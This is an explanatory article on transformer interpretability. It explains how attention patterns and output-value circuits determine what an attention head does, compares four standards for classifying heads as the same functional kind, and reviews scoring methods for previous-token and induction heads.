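# When Two Attention Heads Are the Same Kind: Attention Patterns and Output-Value Circuits

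## How an attention head chooses where to look and what to carry

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given a piece of text, it produces a probability at every position for each possible next word or word fragment. Much of the computation treats each position separately. Information moves between positions through attention heads, small units that run side by side within a layer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 93 layers with 96 attention heads each.

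Interpretability researchers sort attention heads into kinds. A "previous-token head", for instance, puts most of its attention on the position just before the current one. The name describes where the head looks but not what information it carries from there. Researchers name heads this way because attention patterns are easier to interpret. As *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out, anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, but the content a head moves is a dense vector whose coordinates may not correspond to anything a person could name.

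Two heads that look in the same places may still do different things, and describing the difference exactly takes a little linear algebra. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out most of that algebra while analyzing attention-only toy transformers with at most two layers.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every head reads from and adds its output to. In the standard design, the vector at a position equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added there. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts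 these scores into probabilities.

"Reading" from the stream means multiplying its vector by a matrix, and "writing" to it means adding a vector. The stream is wide, from hundreds of numbers per position in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. A head can deal with only a small part of what the stream holds, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily write to parts that do not overlap. Some recent models complicate this slightly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel residual vectors per position, though each layer still receives one vector of ordinary width.

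### One head, step by step

A standard head has four matrices of its own. The query, key and value matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each map a residual vector of length d_model to a shorter vector of length d_head. The output matrix, W_O, maps a vector of length d_head back to length d_model. The column vector x_i is the residual vector at position i. The standard computation, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses as its starting point, runs as follows.

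1. Compute a query q_i = W_Q x_i for the current position and a key k_j = W_K x_j for each available position j. In a language model, the available positions are the current one and those before it.
2. Score each pair by the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by the square root of d_head.
3. Apply the softmax function to the scores for position i: exponentiate each one and divide by their total. The results are the attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to 1.
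4. Compute a value v_j = W_V x_j for each available position.
5. Mix the values using the weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
6. Expand the mixture to full length, h_i = W_O r_i, and add it to the residual stream at position i.

The attention pattern A is the table of all the weights A_ij, with one row for each position that looks and one column for each position it can look at. Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so one can treat W_Q and W_K as a single object, the QK circuit. The value and output matrices likewise act as a single matrix, W_O W_V, called the OV matrix or W_OV. The path through it is the OV circuit. Many authors write vectors as rows, so the same product appears as W_V W_O. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, as do Zhang and colleagues.

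For a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues extend the multiplication back to the input tokens and forward to the logits. The OV circuit then becomes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, showing how much attending to one raises or lowers the logit of the other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries for each head, which is probably one reason people prefer to look at the attention pattern A.

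Most newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the QK circuit becomes W_Qᵀ R W_K, where the rotation R depends on how far apart the two positions are. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. In newer models, the weights also need not sum to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* adds a learned term to the total in step 3, which lets a head's weights add up to almost 0.

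### Why the heads of a layer add up

The usual description of a layer makes the heads look more entangled than they are. In the original 2017 design, the layer stacks the short vectors r from all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. But the large matrix is just the heads' own output matrices placed side by side, and each block of columns multiplies only the numbers that came from its own head. With two heads:

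[W_O¹ W_O²] · [r¹ ; r²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r²

Stacking the head outputs and multiplying them once by the output matrix is faster than running every head alone and adding up what each one writes, but the result is identical. What a head writes is therefore a definite vector, so it makes sense to ask whether two heads write the same thing. This also holds for some modified designs. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* projects the head outputs in groups to an intermediate vector and then projects again, but two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so each head still has its own term in the sum.

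### The two factors

Steps 4 to 6 collapse into one line. Since W_O is linear, it can move inside the sum:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

To write this for all positions at once, picture x as a grid with one row per position and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. Mixing positions acts on one side of the grid, and transforming vectors acts on the other. The symbol ⊗, the tensor or Kronecker product, pairs an operation on positions with an operation on coordinates. In this notation, with Id for "leave this side alone", computing the values is Id ⊗ W_V, mixing them is A ⊗ Id, and expanding the result is Id ⊗ W_O. Products of such pairs multiply side by side, left with left and right with right, which gives

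h(x) = (Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) x = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The left factor, A, moves vectors between positions without changing their contents. The right factor, W_OV = W_O W_V, changes the contents in the same way at every position. If we stack all the position vectors into one long vector, A ⊗ W_OV becomes a large matrix made of blocks. The block that carries information from position j to position i is the number A_ij times the matrix W_OV, so the blocks differ only in scale.

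The attention pattern contributes exactly one number for each pair of positions. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) makes the same point about a small transformer that multiplies two operands, where the QK circuit determines how much information moves from each operand but not what that information is.

It also follows that a standard head can treat near and far tokens differently only by changing how much weight it gives them. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) regard this as a defect and remove it by rotating the values as well. The fixed product W_O W_V then becomes W_O R W_V, where the rotation R changes with distance, and the clean split into two factors no longer holds. They report that *DeepSeek-V4* obtains the same operation in a different way. In such a model, a head has one OV matrix for each distance.

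### A worked example

Suppose the text is "the cat sat", the residual stream has two numbers per position, and the head has d_head = 1, so queries, keys and values are single numbers. Let W_Q = [4.16 −2.08], W_K = [−1 0], W_V = [3 1], and let W_O be the column (1, −2). At the current position, the third, the residual vector (1, 1) gives the query 4.16 − 2.08 = 2.08.

| Position | Token | Residual vector | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
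|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | (1, 0) | −1 | −2.08 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 2 | cat | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | sat | (1, 1) | −1 | −2.08 | 0.1 | 4 |

Exponentiating the scores gives 0.125, 1 and 0.125, and dividing these by their total of 1.25 gives weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. At this position, the head attends mostly to the previous token. The weighted sum of the values is 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.5, and multiplying it by W_O gives the head's output, (1.5, −3). Adding this output to the stream changes the third position from (1, 1) to (2.5, −2).

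The factored formula gives the same output by doing the steps in a different order. Mixing the residual vectors first gives (0.2, 0.9). The OV matrix here has rows [3 1] and [−6 −2], and applying it to (0.2, 0.9) gives (1.5, −3). Since this head carries one number, its output always lies on the line through the origin and (1, −2), whatever the text.

### How separable the halves are

Elhage and colleagues say that which tokens a head moves information from is "completely separable" from what information it moves. To defend this, they imagine running a model on a text, recording every head's attention pattern, and then running it again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, each head only multiplies its input by fixed attention weights and a fixed matrix, so its output is linear in its input. If the model has nothing but attention heads, the whole computation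 up to the logits is linear too.

In the worked example, if all three residual vectors are doubled and the weights are held at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the head writes (3, −6), exactly twice what it wrote before. If the head recomputes its weights, the scores grow fourfold, nearly all the attention lands on "cat", and the head writes about (2, −4). The head is non-linear only because A depends on the residual vectors. With A frozen, the head is linear, and because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the head's output into the shares that came from each earlier layer. Researchers also freeze attention patterns in real experiments.

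Freezing the attention pattern makes a head linear only under some conditions. Layer normalisation rescales each residual vector before the head reads it, by an amount that depends on the vector. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of this step into the neighbouring matrices and treat the scale as a varying multiplier, so strict linearity requires freezing the scale too. Gating is a bigger problem. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inserts a gate between the value and output matrices, which multiplies each number in r_i by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x_i. Freezing the pattern then no longer makes the head linear, and its effective OV matrix varies with the attending position.

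Gates are no longer unusual. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers use a gated form of attention, and the other 69 use linear attention, which has no softmax over positions. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the November 2026 successor keeps the 69 linear layers and replaces the 24 gated ones with another gated design. The two-factor formula is exact for the standard head, but anyone applying it to the newest models has to check what still holds.

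Even in a standard head, the two halves are separable only in the thought experiment's sense, because both read the same residual stream. If an earlier layer adds something at the position of "cat", it can change both the key and the value there, and so change both how much the head draws from "cat" and what it gets. A frozen run keeps only the change in what the head gets.

Training also fits the two circuits to each other, because it adjusts all four matrices to reduce the same prediction error. In the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, most heads copy. The OV circuit raises the probability of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next. Neither circuit would be much use without the other. The pairing also produces characteristic mistakes. A single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at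 bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit receives "keep" but not the current word, "in" or "at".

Because of this interdependence, an attention pattern can be misleading when read alone. Heads often attend to a default position when nothing matches their query, and Elhage and colleagues observed that the value vectors at these positions are small. The pattern then shows heavy attention where the head moves almost nothing. This is common. In the ungated baseline that Qiu and colleagues trained, the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention on average. In the model that *DeepSeek-V4* describes, all heads in a layer share one vector per entry, which serves as both key and value, so the two halves are not even built from separate parts.

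Two heads with the same A on some text draw on the same positions in the same proportions. Their QK circuits may still differ, because adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. Sharing A places no constraint on their OV matrices. For example, if a second head had the same W_Q, W_K and W_V as the head in the worked example but W_O = (−1, 2), it would write (−1.5, 3), exactly cancelling the first head's output.

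Trained models contain heads with matching attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues remark that a second head sometimes has the same pattern as the first because one head's value vector has too few dimensions to carry all the information that needs to be moved. In a four-layer language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most heads in one layer attended to the previous token to some degree. They had to examine the OV matrices to investigate whether those heads carried different information or the same information.

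## Four standards for calling two heads the same kind

Whether two previous-token heads are the same functional kind depends on how much they must have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing a component's role both by what activates it and by what happens after it activates. An attention pattern doesn't describe what happens afterwards.

### Definitions

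Let g and h be two heads, and let D be a stated set of texts. There are at least four standards for calling g and h the same.

- Pattern standard: on every text in D, g and h have the same attention pattern A.
- Pattern-and-OV standard: g and h meet the pattern standard and also have the same OV matrix.
- Effect standard: on every text in D, removing g changes the model's logits exactly as removing h does.
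- Place standard: g and h draw on the same earlier components, and the same later components read what they write.

The OV comparison uses the product W_O W_V rather than the two matrices separately. Doubling W_V and halving W_O doesn't change what the head does. Neither does any other invertible linear change to the short vectors that W_V passes to W_O, provided W_O undoes it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the QK and OV products as the canonical representation of a head.

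For the effect standard, "removing" a head can mean setting its output to zero or to its average. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the result of an intervention can vary with the procedure and the metric.

The place standard has to record how components connect as well as which ones do. Elhage and colleagues distinguish between an earlier head feeding a later head's queries, its keys or its values. If g and h are in different models, we can't tell whether they connect to "the same component" until we have matched the other components across the models too, so the place standard cannot classify heads one at a time.

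Trained heads rarely match exactly, so comparing them also requires a measure of distance and a cutoff. Researchers have not agreed on these even for attention patterns. *The heads hypothesis* (2021), a study of Google's language model BERT, found that earlier work had assigned "functional roles" to heads without a uniform scoring function or threshold.

### Which standards imply which

This table shows whether two heads in one model that meet one standard (the row) must also meet each of the others (the columns).

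| Heads share | Pattern | Pattern and OV | Effect | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | – | No | No | No |
| Pattern and OV | Yes | – | Only in the same layer | Same readers in the same layer; sources may differ |
| Effect | No | No | – | No |
| Place | No | No | No | – |

Two heads can share an attention pattern and meet none of the other standards. In the worked example above, reversing the sign of W_O reversed the output without changing the pattern. If g writes into directions that later components read, and h writes only into directions that none of them read, the two heads differ in place as well.

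Two heads in the same layer that share a pattern and an OV matrix write the same vector at every position. Removing either one leaves the same residual stream, so their effects match. Any component that reads one head's output also reads the other's. Their sources can still differ, because two different QK circuits may produce the same pattern on every text in D.

Two heads can have the same effect with different attention patterns. In the worked example, weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would give the same weighted sum, 1.5, so a head with those weights and the same OV matrix would write the same vector. This is more likely in longer texts, because the head combines more positions into a vector of fixed length. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that a head's output does not determine its attention weights when there are more positions than the rank of the matrix whose rows the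 head mixes. According to *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), the weights remain identifiable as long as the text has no more tokens than the value vector has entries, which limits the text to a short paragraph for a vector of length 128.

Two heads with equal effects can also have different OV matrices and different places in the circuit. After A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B; some definitions also require it to raise the probability of B. It finds B because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has written the identity of A at B's position, where the induction head's keys pick it up. Suppose a model predicts repeated text only through one such pair, nothing else reads the previous-token head, and the induction head writes nothing when it finds no match. Removing either head then deletes the same prediction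 on every text. Yet the two heads attend to different positions and carry different information, and the previous-token head supplies input to the induction head.

Two heads can meet the place standard, with the same sources and readers, while one attends one position back and the other attends two back. They can also have the same attention pattern while one adds what the other subtracts.

Many of these failures depend on D being limited. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if the heads of a layer have distinct QK products and their outputs sum to zero on every input, then all their OV matrices are zero. If two heads always write the same vector, flipping the sign of one head's OV matrix makes their outputs sum to zero on every input. If their QK products differed, both OV matrices would then have to be zero. So two heads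 with non-zero OV matrices that agree on every input must have the same QK product, and therefore the same attention pattern. They must also have the same OV matrix, because on an input with a single position the only attention weight is 1, so each head's output is its OV matrix applied to that position's vector.

The same authors extend the result to whole layers. Under conditions that randomly initialised weights almost always meet, two attention layers compute the same function only if their heads have the same QK and OV products, possibly in a different order. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding theorem for models that encode position by rotating queries and keys. The rotation leaves the query and key matrices less freedom to vary. In these theorems, "every input" means every sequence of vectors, including sequences that no text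 would produce. The theorems also concern what heads write, so they do not show that heads with equal effects on the final logits have the same QK and OV products.

### Three test cases

A previous-token head and a copy of it with a zero output matrix have the same attention pattern on every text, so they are the same kind by the pattern standard. The other three standards separate them, provided the original head has some effect. The effect standard also groups the copy with every other head in the model that has no effect, whatever their attention patterns. Under the place standard, the copy still takes input from earlier parts of the model, but no later part uses its output.

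Suppose we move the previous-token head of the two-layer induction circuit, with all four of its matrices, into the second layer beside the induction head. It keeps its OV matrix, and if its queries and keys depend only on position, it also keeps its attention pattern, so under that condition it meets the pattern-and-OV standard. But it fails the effect and place standards. The induction head reads the residual stream before anything in its own layer writes to it, so it no longer receives the identity of A, and the circuit no longer predicts B. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that induction heads develop in their toy models only if there are at least two attention layers.

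In the remaining case, whether two heads count as the same kind depends on the choice of D. Suppose g and h sit in the same layer and share an OV matrix, but g attends to the previous word and h attends to the latest capitalised word before the current one. In headlines that capitalise every word, the two heads have identical patterns and write identical vectors after the first word. Under the pattern, pattern-and-OV and effect standards, they are therefore one kind on headlines, but they are different kinds on ordinary prose. Under the place standard, they can differ even on headlines if h's keys rely on an earlier component that marks capitals. Because the QK products differ, Tran, Vo and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some input distinguishes the heads, but it doesn't show how to find one.

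This worry applies to real heads as well as contrived ones. An article on HeadVis, a visualisation tool, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that an early-layer head that computes line width is polysemantic. A researcher who tested that head only on text with fixed line widths could easily miss whatever else it does. All four standards also assume that a single head is a sensible thing to classify, which is uncertain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that attention heads often don't map cleanly onto functionally meaningful roles.

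### Is a shared pattern enough?

The argument for the pattern standard is that a head's function is to route information between positions and its attention pattern is that routing, so heads with the same pattern have the same function. Elhage and colleagues come close to the first premise when they call moving information "the fundamental action of attention heads".

But they also describe heads that do not fit it. Some heads attend mainly to the current position and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, which roughly means they write the negative of part of what they read. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these heads may delete information to free up room in the residual stream. Such a head moves almost nothing between positions, and its attention pattern does not show whether it deletes anything.

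The premise that the attention pattern is the routing is even weaker, because heads often attend to default positions with small value vectors. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that a surprisingly large amount of BERT's attention goes to a separator token, and argues that the model uses this as a "sort of no-op". Even when the value vector is large, the attended position is a poor guide to what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream at a token often has subspaces set aside for information about other tokens. If an early-layer head and a late-layer head both attend to the word "sat", the first may pick up the word itself and the second may pick up the subject of the sentence.

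The best reply is the more modest claim that a head's attention pattern limits what the head can do. A head cannot move information from a position to which it gives no weight. If all of its weight falls on the previous token, it cannot fetch a name from fifty tokens back unless an earlier layer has already moved the name to the previous token's position. The pattern therefore rules out many functions, and computing it takes little computation, so it is a good way to find candidates. That is a reason to start from patterns, but not to define functional kinds by them, as the head with a zero OV matrix shows.

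### Does adding the OV matrix settle it?

Supporters of the pattern-and-OV standard can point to the formula h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x. If two heads match in both A and W_OV, they produce the same output from the same input. The theorems above strengthen this argument by showing that the QK and OV products fully determine what an attention layer computes.

The standard compares heads on the same input, but heads in different places in a model can receive different inputs. The moved previous-token head keeps the same factors, but it receives a different residual stream and different components use its output. The standard can therefore group heads within one model that contribute very different things.

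Comparing raw OV matrices between independently trained models will miss heads that do the same thing. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A rotation R turns a head's OV matrix W_OV into R W_OV Rᵀ, which can change every entry of the matrix while leaving all attention patterns and predictions the same.

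Tran, Bui and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their experiments. They took six-layer models with four heads per layer, reset the first attention layer, and retrained only that layer from different random starts, so the retrained layers had to work with the same residual stream. They then paired heads using the sum of the squared distances between their QK products and between their OV products. To judge a pairing, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the loss rose along the way. Of the 24 possible pairings, the one their method chose ranked between 2.2 and 4.7 on average, depending on the dataset and the position encoding. When they retrained entire models on large datasets, no pairing they tried removed the rise in loss. Those models may still have had matching heads, since the researchers say they cannot rule out a better alignment.

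A defender of the pattern-and-OV standard can accept all this and say that the standard concerns what a head is able to do. The moved head could still do its old job if someone put it back. Comparing weights is the right way to predict what a head would do in new surroundings, as long as the residual streams use the same coordinates and the QK products also match. Matching patterns on D are not enough to make that prediction, as the headline example shows.

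### Does only causal role count?

A different tradition, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, defines function by contribution. In the philosopher Robert Cummins's account, a component's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping explains circulation. Applied to attention heads, this means patterns and matrices matter only as means to a head's contribution. As we would expect, the idle copy then differs in function from the original because it contributes nothing, and the moved head differs because it no longer contributes what it did.

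Critics of Cummins complain that his account counts too many effects as functions. A bit of dirt lodged in a pipe may act as a one-way valve, and a heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood. Cummins replies that no objective line separates functions from side effects, and that what counts as a function depends on which capacity one wants to explain. This seems right for heads, if a little uncomfortable. A head that copies names also changes the length of the residual vector, and someone studying layer normalisation might care only about the change in length.

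Effects are also hard to measure. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role, which an ablation alone cannot. Later components can partly compensate for an ablated head, by amounts that vary with the input. Suppose heads g and h supply the same fact, and the components that read it need only one copy. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so the effect standard groups both with the idle heads, although removing them together would destroy the behaviour. Neuroscientists have found a similar problem in zebra finches, where briefly silencing a song region disrupts singing immediately but a permanent lesion causes only a temporary deficit.

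Researchers may also learn little from a kind defined by effects alone. Philosophers call a functional kind multiply realised when physically different things perform the same function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Lawrence Shapiro objects that if the realisers share the properties that matter to the function, they are not really different realisations. If they do not share them, the only laws true of all of them are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. For example, the idealised previous-token head and induction head have equal effects on repeated text, but a researcher would learn very little about one from knowing how the other works.

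Hu and colleagues address much of this problem by asking researchers to state what operation a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have effects, which intermediate quantities should change, and which should not. For two heads, that means comparing their effects on intermediate quantities as well as on the logits. Researchers would then quickly distinguish the two heads in the induction circuit, because removing the previous-token head changes the induction head's pattern, while removing the induction head leaves the previous-token head's pattern unchanged. This causal-role standard is much more demanding than the effect standard, but also much more informative.

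### Letting the question decide

The right standard probably depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to suppress a behaviour by removing heads needs to know the heads' effects. Attention patterns may be enough for a researcher studying how attention to the previous token arises in training, who can sensibly count the idle copy as the same kind.

The philosopher Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type always involves some convention. Sun and Toneva (2026) reach a related position mathematically in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where they define when two models share an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because leaving out the level leads to pathological definitions.

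Their experiments show how sameness can come in degrees. They built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using four methods based on sorting and two based on counting. A higher score means that two groups of models are harder to tell apart by the similarity of their internal representations. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting against counting scored 0.01. So the sorting methods are much more like each other than like counting, but they can still be told apart. On sentences where the model must work out who received something, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.73 and 0.92 within their own families but only 0.13 across them. These scores compare whole computations, so they don't show whether any two individual heads are the same kind.

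A researcher could pick the standard after seeing the results, since even two heads that differ in every measured respect count as "the same" under a loose enough description. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a similar complaint about multiple realisation in the brain. They argued that philosophers classified mental states coarsely and brain states finely, then announced that one mental state had many physical bases. A researcher could easily make the same mistake by grouping heads under a loose label such as "copying" and then remarking on how varied their weights are.

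The reply is to specify the question first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether mechanistic explanations are unique, suggests stating an explanation's pragmatic goals explicitly. Once a researcher has named the standard, the set of texts and the tolerance, whether two heads meet that standard is a matter of fact. The implications in the table do not depend on anyone's interests either. This view therefore seems the most defensible of the four, though it does not justify a claim about what heads contribute to behaviour when the only evidence is a shared attention pattern.

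### Trott's axes and the Pythia study

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model could correspond to a mechanism in another. Matching heads by number would not work, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

| Axis | Example of a claim about heads in several models |
|---|---|
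| Functional | Heads that perform function X exist in all of them |
| Positional | These heads sit about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | They emerge after about 2 billion training tokens |
| Relational | They sit in the layer right after heads that perform Y |
| Configurational | They occupy the same region of weight space |

In the later essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott's example of the functional axis is that knocking out each circuit changes each model's behaviour in a similar way. This is the effect standard applied across models. The relational axis corresponds to the place standard, and a match between OV matrices would belong on the configurational axis. Agreement in position or timing is evidence that two heads are the same kind, but not part of what makes them so, because a head could do the same job in an earlier layer or learn it later in training.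 Trott takes much the same view, calling functional alignment "probably the only strictly necessary axis" and arguing that agreement on other axes adds confidence. Induction heads do well by this measure, since they appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always work with previous-token heads.

To try out the axes, Trott studied previous-token heads, which he calls "1-back" heads, in the Pythia family of language models. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each that differed in their random seeds. For each of these 36 models he took 16 checkpoints from training and ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

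R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_{i,i−1}, summed over i = 2, …, n,

which is the average share of attention that the head gives to the preceding token.

Strong 1-back attention emerged at nearly the same time in all the models, at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest score in every model at every checkpoint explained 95 percent of the variance. The trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

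They agreed less on location. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and location varied more between model sizes than between seeds. When Trott instead scored heads by dividing 1-back attention by each token's attention to itself, the timing findings held but the location findings changed.

Trott says that he measured attention, not function. The study is less strict than the pattern standard, because a score of 0.5 could come from a head that gives half its attention to the preceding token everywhere, or from one that gives it all of its attention at half the positions and none at the rest. The curves follow only the highest-scoring head in each model, so they do not show how many 1-back heads a model has. The score also leaves out the OV matrix, so two models could have the same curve even if their best 1-back heads carried entirely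 different information.

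## Sorting heads by where they attend

Trott's 1-back score reduces an attention pattern to one number, and most labels for heads start with a similar score. A researcher picks the position that a certain kind of head should attend to, averages each head's attention to that position, and sets a cutoff. The calculation does not use the value or output matrices.

### Scores and cutoffs

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use the same formula as Trott to score previous-token heads, but average the score over random token sequences instead of stories. Random tokens make the score depend on position, whereas in a story a head might attend to the previous word because of what the word is.

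The induction score uses a block of L random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. The token at position L + i, in the copy, first appeared at position i, so the token that followed it last time is at position i + 1. The score is the average attention to that position:

S_ind = (1/(L − 1)) Σ_i A_{L+i,i+1}, with i running from 1 to L − 1

Chen and colleagues choose L between 8 and 20 and average over 100 such sequences. Heads score about 0.1 early in training, and they treat an induction head as formed once its score reaches 0.4 to 0.5.

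Here is the calculation for one head with L = 3. Each row of the table shows how one position divides its attention.

| Position | 1 fig | 2 oak | 3 rug | 4 fig | 5 oak | 6 rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fig | 1 | | | | | |
| 2 oak | 0.8 | 0.2 | | | | |
| 3 rug | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | | |
| 4 fig | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| 5 oak | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| 6 rug | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

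The copy begins at position 4, where "fig" should attend to the "oak" at position 2 and does so with weight 0.7. At position 5, "oak" should attend to the "rug" at position 3 and does so with weight 0.5. The induction score is the average, (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. The formula leaves out position 6 because the token after the first "rug" is in the copy, not the original block.

The same head has a previous-token score of (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1)/5 = 0.22. Most of the score comes from position 2, where the previous token is also the first token of the text. This head attends heavily to the first token when it has nothing to match, so a very short text inflates its previous-token score.

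Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, instead divides a head's attention to its target by what an even spread would give:

selectivity = (attention to the target positions) / (1/(T − k))

Here T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. Xu computes the ratio for six targets: the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token (induction), the previous token, an earlier occurrence of the current token, the first token, the current token itself, and the tokens two to five positions back. Xu assigns each head to the class where its ratio is highest, if that ratio is at least 30. When choosing heads to ablate, Xu requires a ratio of at least 50 for induction and 100 for previous-token attention.

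A head can meet the cutoff ratio of 30 with only about 12 percent of its attention on the target, because Xu's test sequences have 256 tokens and the baseline for one target is 1/255. A ratio of 50 takes 20 percent, and 100 takes 39 percent. On a text of 20 tokens, no head could qualify, because the highest possible ratio is 19. Xu also mentions previous-token ratios above a million, which this formula cannot produce on such texts, so some of the figures presumably use a different baseline. Anyone using a cutoff from another study needs to check the text length and baseline, especially since a head's role label can change with the cutoff.

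Xu tested the induction cutoff of 50 by ablating heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The heads above the cutoff accounted for 94 percent of the effect on accuracy in Pythia 1B, 95 percent in OLMo 1B and 100 percent in OLMoE 1B-7B. But the intact models solved only 4.05, 1.00 and 4.80 percent of the 2,000 induction sequences, respectively, so in OLMo 1B the whole effect is about 20 sequences.

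### Two definitions of an induction head

The head in the table attends like an induction head, but whether it is one depends on the definition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, require a head to do two things on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In ordinary text, a head might attend to a token just because it is a plausible next word, so they use random tokens.

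They score copying separately, on 25 random tokens. They multiply what the head writes by the model's final matrix, which gives the head's direct effect on every logit. They then subtract the mean, set negative values to zero, and compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sample. The result is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where a head that raises only the logits of other tokens scores −1.

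Many later studies keep only the first property. Xu counts a head as an induction head if it attends strongly enough from the second A to B, and calls this "the same operational definition" that Olsson and colleagues used, although Xu's version omits copying. Chen and colleagues describe induction heads as raising the probability of B, but mostly use the attention score to track how the heads develop.

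The two definitions admit different heads:

| What the head does after A B … A | Attention alone | Prefix matching and copying |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to B and raises B's logit | Yes | Yes |
| Attends to B and lowers B's logit | Yes | No |
| Attends to B and writes almost nothing | Yes | No |
| Attends to B and writes something that a later layer turns into a prediction of B | Yes | Not by the direct-effect score |
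| Raises B's logit without attending to B | No | No |

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads that score well on prefix matching but have negative copying scores. They named these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads. A researcher who defines induction heads by attention alone would group them with heads that copy, even though the two do opposite things. The stricter definition also has a gap, shown in the fourth row, because the copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits.

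The definitions agree more often than not. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially when the prefix-matching score was very high. So a search based only on attention patterns will mostly find heads that copy, but it can't identify the ones that don't.

Chen and colleagues also have evidence that leaving out the value and output matrices loses something. Their method estimates how much each training text contributed to a given head by calculating how a little extra weight on that text would change a measure of the head. They then repeat the highest-ranked texts during training to see whether the head forms sooner. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, they ranked about a million texts and repeated the top 100,000.

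Their standard measure for an induction head is how much its output directly raises the logit of B, which depends on all four of the head's matrices. They also tried the prefix-matching score, which doesn't depend on the head's values or outputs. The texts they found with this score sped up the head's formation less than those found with the standard measure. They conclude that matching the right prefix is not enough to capture what an induction head does. They show the comparison as training curves and don't give a number for the size of the gap. The comparison is also only indirect evidence about how to classify a finished induction head, because it concerns which texts help form one.

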